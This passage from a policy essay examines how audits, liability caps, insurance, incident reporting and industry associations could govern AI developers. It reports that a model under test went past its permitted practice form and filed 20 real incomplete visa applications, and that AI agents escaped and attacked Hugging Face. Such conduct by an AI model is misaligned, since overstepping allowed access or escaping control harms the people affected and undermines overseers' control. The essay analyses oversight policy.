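Auditors can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, examining a model's internal workings or studying records of its real use. All three need the deeper access that Brundage and colleagues propose. Realistic tests also carry risks. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications.

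Despite these weaknesses, an auditor can establish fairly reliably whether a company ran its promised tests, guarded its models against theft and acted on warnings from its staff. Courts also consider this kind of conduct when they decide negligence claims. An audit is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, so a legislature that treated a clean report as proof of safety would give developers too much credit.

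### Who audits, and what an auditor would owe

Company auditing shows that inspectors' judgement can weaken when their clients pay them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between the industry and audit work. They also want researchers to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

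A strict two-year waiting period would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing, because the field is so small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and another of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who advised on the report, now works for OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they show how few experts there are and how quickly they move between policy work, government and AI developers.

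An auditor also has to think about its own liability. Suppose one charges $5 million and carelessly misses a weakness in a model's defences, which criminals then use to cause $5 billion of damage. Few firms would take the work if they could owe the full loss, and a non-profit could pay almost none of it anyway. But an auditor that could owe nothing would have less reason to be careful. Studies of American company auditors after 1995 suggest that this danger is real.

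Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. An auditor would be protected only if it followed established best practice, and legislators would have to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Such a gap could easily appear if the developer's liability were capped too. With losses of $5 billion and a cap of $500 million, the victims could recover nothing from the auditor and would bear $4.5 billion themselves. A safe harbour for auditors is therefore much easier to justify if the developer stays fully liable.

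Auditors may fear losing the right to audit more than being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that governments require audits when buying AI for purposes such as health and defence. This would give developers a commercial reason to hire an auditor without limiting victims' compensation.

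### Insuring rare losses that arrive together

Australian liability caps generally follow the insurance market, so a similar bargain for AI developers would depend on what insurers are willing to sell. In January 2026, insurers had requests pending with governments to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle these requests quickly "one way or the other", because developers and their customers need to know where they stand. They also suggested that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

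New state bills add to the uncertainty. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advises insurers to consider adding terms specific to AI. It describes bills that would let people sue over fake intimate images, companion chatbots, personalised prices and much else. A Florida bill would let children and their guardians sue over companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. If one design fault affected 50,000 children in the state, the claims could reach $500 million, even though a single claim looks easy to insure.

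Insurers can cope with many claims if the claims are independent. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 accountants, each of whom has a 1% chance of a full claim this year. The insurer expects ten claims costing $100 million, and would very rarely see more than 20. If it instead sells the same cover to 1,000 hospitals that all use one AI model, with a 1% chance that a fault in the model hits all of them, the expected cost is still $100 million. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, and it has to be able to pay that amount.

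An insurer also has to estimate the 1% annual risk of a disaster. Ten years without one would not help much, because there would be a one in 20 chance of that record even if the true annual risk were 26%. For $1 billion of cover, a premium based on that record alone could be anything from a token sum to $260 million. The record would also come from models that developers had long since replaced.

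Insurers might respond by selling only low limits or by excluding the largest losses. A liability cap tied to available insurance would then be low even for the worst disasters. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which suggests a ceiling for the whole market. A single developer might be able to buy much less cover.

A specialist insurer such as the AI Underwriting Company, where Trout works, can learn more about a developer's safeguards than a general insurer can. It might charge less for a model that had passed a demanding audit, which would give the developer a reason to improve even without a liability cap. But if most of the insurer's customers relied on the same three or four models, one fault could still bring claims from many of them in the same week, and the insurer would need larger companies to share the cost.

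A developer could also insure itself by setting money aside. The leading companies could probably meet a claim of a few hundred million dollars this way, so victims of a moderate loss would be compensated. But no insurer would then examine the developer's safety practices.

### Incident reports instead of client complaints

An Australian association can learn of careless work from clients' complaints, but people harmed by an AI model may not know that it was involved. SB 53 and the laws it inspired in New York and Illinois therefore rely on developers to report serious incidents to the state.

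Unlike complaints, a developer's records can reveal a failure that no victim would notice. Anthropic found the visa applications itself and told the government, so nobody at the State Department had to complain. A good reporting system could reveal many such faults before they hurt anyone, whereas a client usually complains after the loss.

The weakness is that the company reports on itself. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of escapes by AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had found the incident. The number of reported incidents would therefore depend partly on how hard outsiders had looked.

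The laws, including Illinois's rule on escaped agents, may also miss serious incidents. OpenAI reported the July escape to the European Union's AI Office, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* contrasts that report with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Ziosi and colleagues urge California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials should sort the reports by urgency.

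Even good reports would give insurers and auditors less consistent data than the Australian Councils have. The Councils can count claims worth more than half the cap, a threshold that means roughly the same thing each year. For AI, officials would first have to decide whether 20 visa applications from one faulty test were one incident or 20. They would also need to know how much each model was used, because ten incidents would be alarming in a million tasks but might not be in a trillion. Developers have these usage figures, and a law could require them to include them in their reports.

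The federal government has begun to build its own system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing it. The next day NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during model training, according to Hoefer.

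### The White House and companies that report

A company may not report an incident if doing so could lead to a fine. The task force first tried threats. On 9 October it declared that "Delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, as Eastland reported. A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had rejected liability exemptions for AI companies (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026).

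The task force then seemed to change its approach. An unnamed official said it had used a closed meeting on 12 November to urge federal agencies to limit enforcement for the next twelve months or longer, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious incidents, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The official said the agencies' usual grounds for acting after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

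The administration's statement about the meeting does not confirm this. Its spokesperson said that members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, including banks and energy companies, to reveal weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. These operators are more likely to be harmed by an AI agent than to have made one. The statement mentioned AI developers only in connection with national standards for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Reuters had described a discussion, not a rule or a new legal protection. The only source for the offer to AI developers is therefore one anonymous official, so a developer's lawyer could not safely rely on it.

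If agencies did adopt the idea, victims would fare better than under a liability cap. Suppose an AI agent escapes and ruins $10 million of equipment at a hospital, and the developer reports it promptly. Federal agencies might impose no penalty, but the hospital could still sue for its whole loss, and it might learn from the report whom to sue. Relief from penalties would therefore not reassure a developer that mainly feared lawsuits. Agencies would also need to withhold the relief from companies that reported only after a researcher had exposed them, or it would reward companies for waiting.

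H.R. 9477, a bill with a Republican sponsor and a Democratic cosponsor, addresses the fear of lawsuits more directly. According to PolicyRisk, it would exempt developers' reports to the government from public disclosure and bar courts and agencies from using material against a developer if the developer created it only to prepare a report. The hospital could still use the log that recorded the agent's escape, because it existed for another reason, but not an analysis that engineers wrote solely for the government. The bill also has penalties of up to $2 million per violation for each day it continues, so a ten-day violation could cost $20 million.

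This narrow protection would make it less risky for developers to be candid, without reducing what a careless developer owes. Its main drawback is secrecy, since victims and researchers might never see the most careful account of what went wrong. Congress took a similar approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about digital threats. Businesses regard the Act as important to their common defence. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

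### Who could act as the association?

The strongest candidate for the association's role in AI is a body formed by the developers. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and Trump has called it morally binding.

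Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The unnamed official at the November meeting said Clayton was already working with the signatories on common standards and expected more companies to join.

A body with six members would struggle to discipline any of them. The chartered accountants' association, CA ANZ, can expel a member and lose little fee income. If an AI association expelled one, it would lose a sixth of its members and any influence over that company's models. The other five would also be judging a competitor, and might be harsh to slow it down or lenient because they expected to need the same favour later. Outside members on the disciplinary panel would help, as they do at CA ANZ.

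Expulsion would also have to harm the company. Accountants risk losing their liability cap and reactor owners risk losing their insurance, but a developer expelled from a voluntary accord would lose little except its reputation. If members had a liability cap, the threat of losing it could serve as the penalty, and this may be the best argument for offering one. But a legislature could achieve the same effect without limiting victims' claims by allowing only members to sell to the government or release their most capable models.

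Each of the other candidates lacks something the role requires. METR has helped shape the developers' policies and now works inside two of the main rival developers, but it has no members and cannot punish anyone. An accreditation body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could discipline auditors but not developers. The government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the authority of the state. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Its judgements would carry less weight if developers thought political favour could change them.

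An association could instead enrol individuals, as the Australian ones mostly do. There are enough engineers and managers who test models and approve releases to form one, and it could expel a careless member without losing a whole company as a member. Their employers would remain fully liable, much as a software company does when it employs a member of the Australian Computer Society. The association would have little power at first, because a company could ask a non-member to approve a release. It would need a law requiring a member's signature for each release, and members who refused to sign would need protection from being fired.
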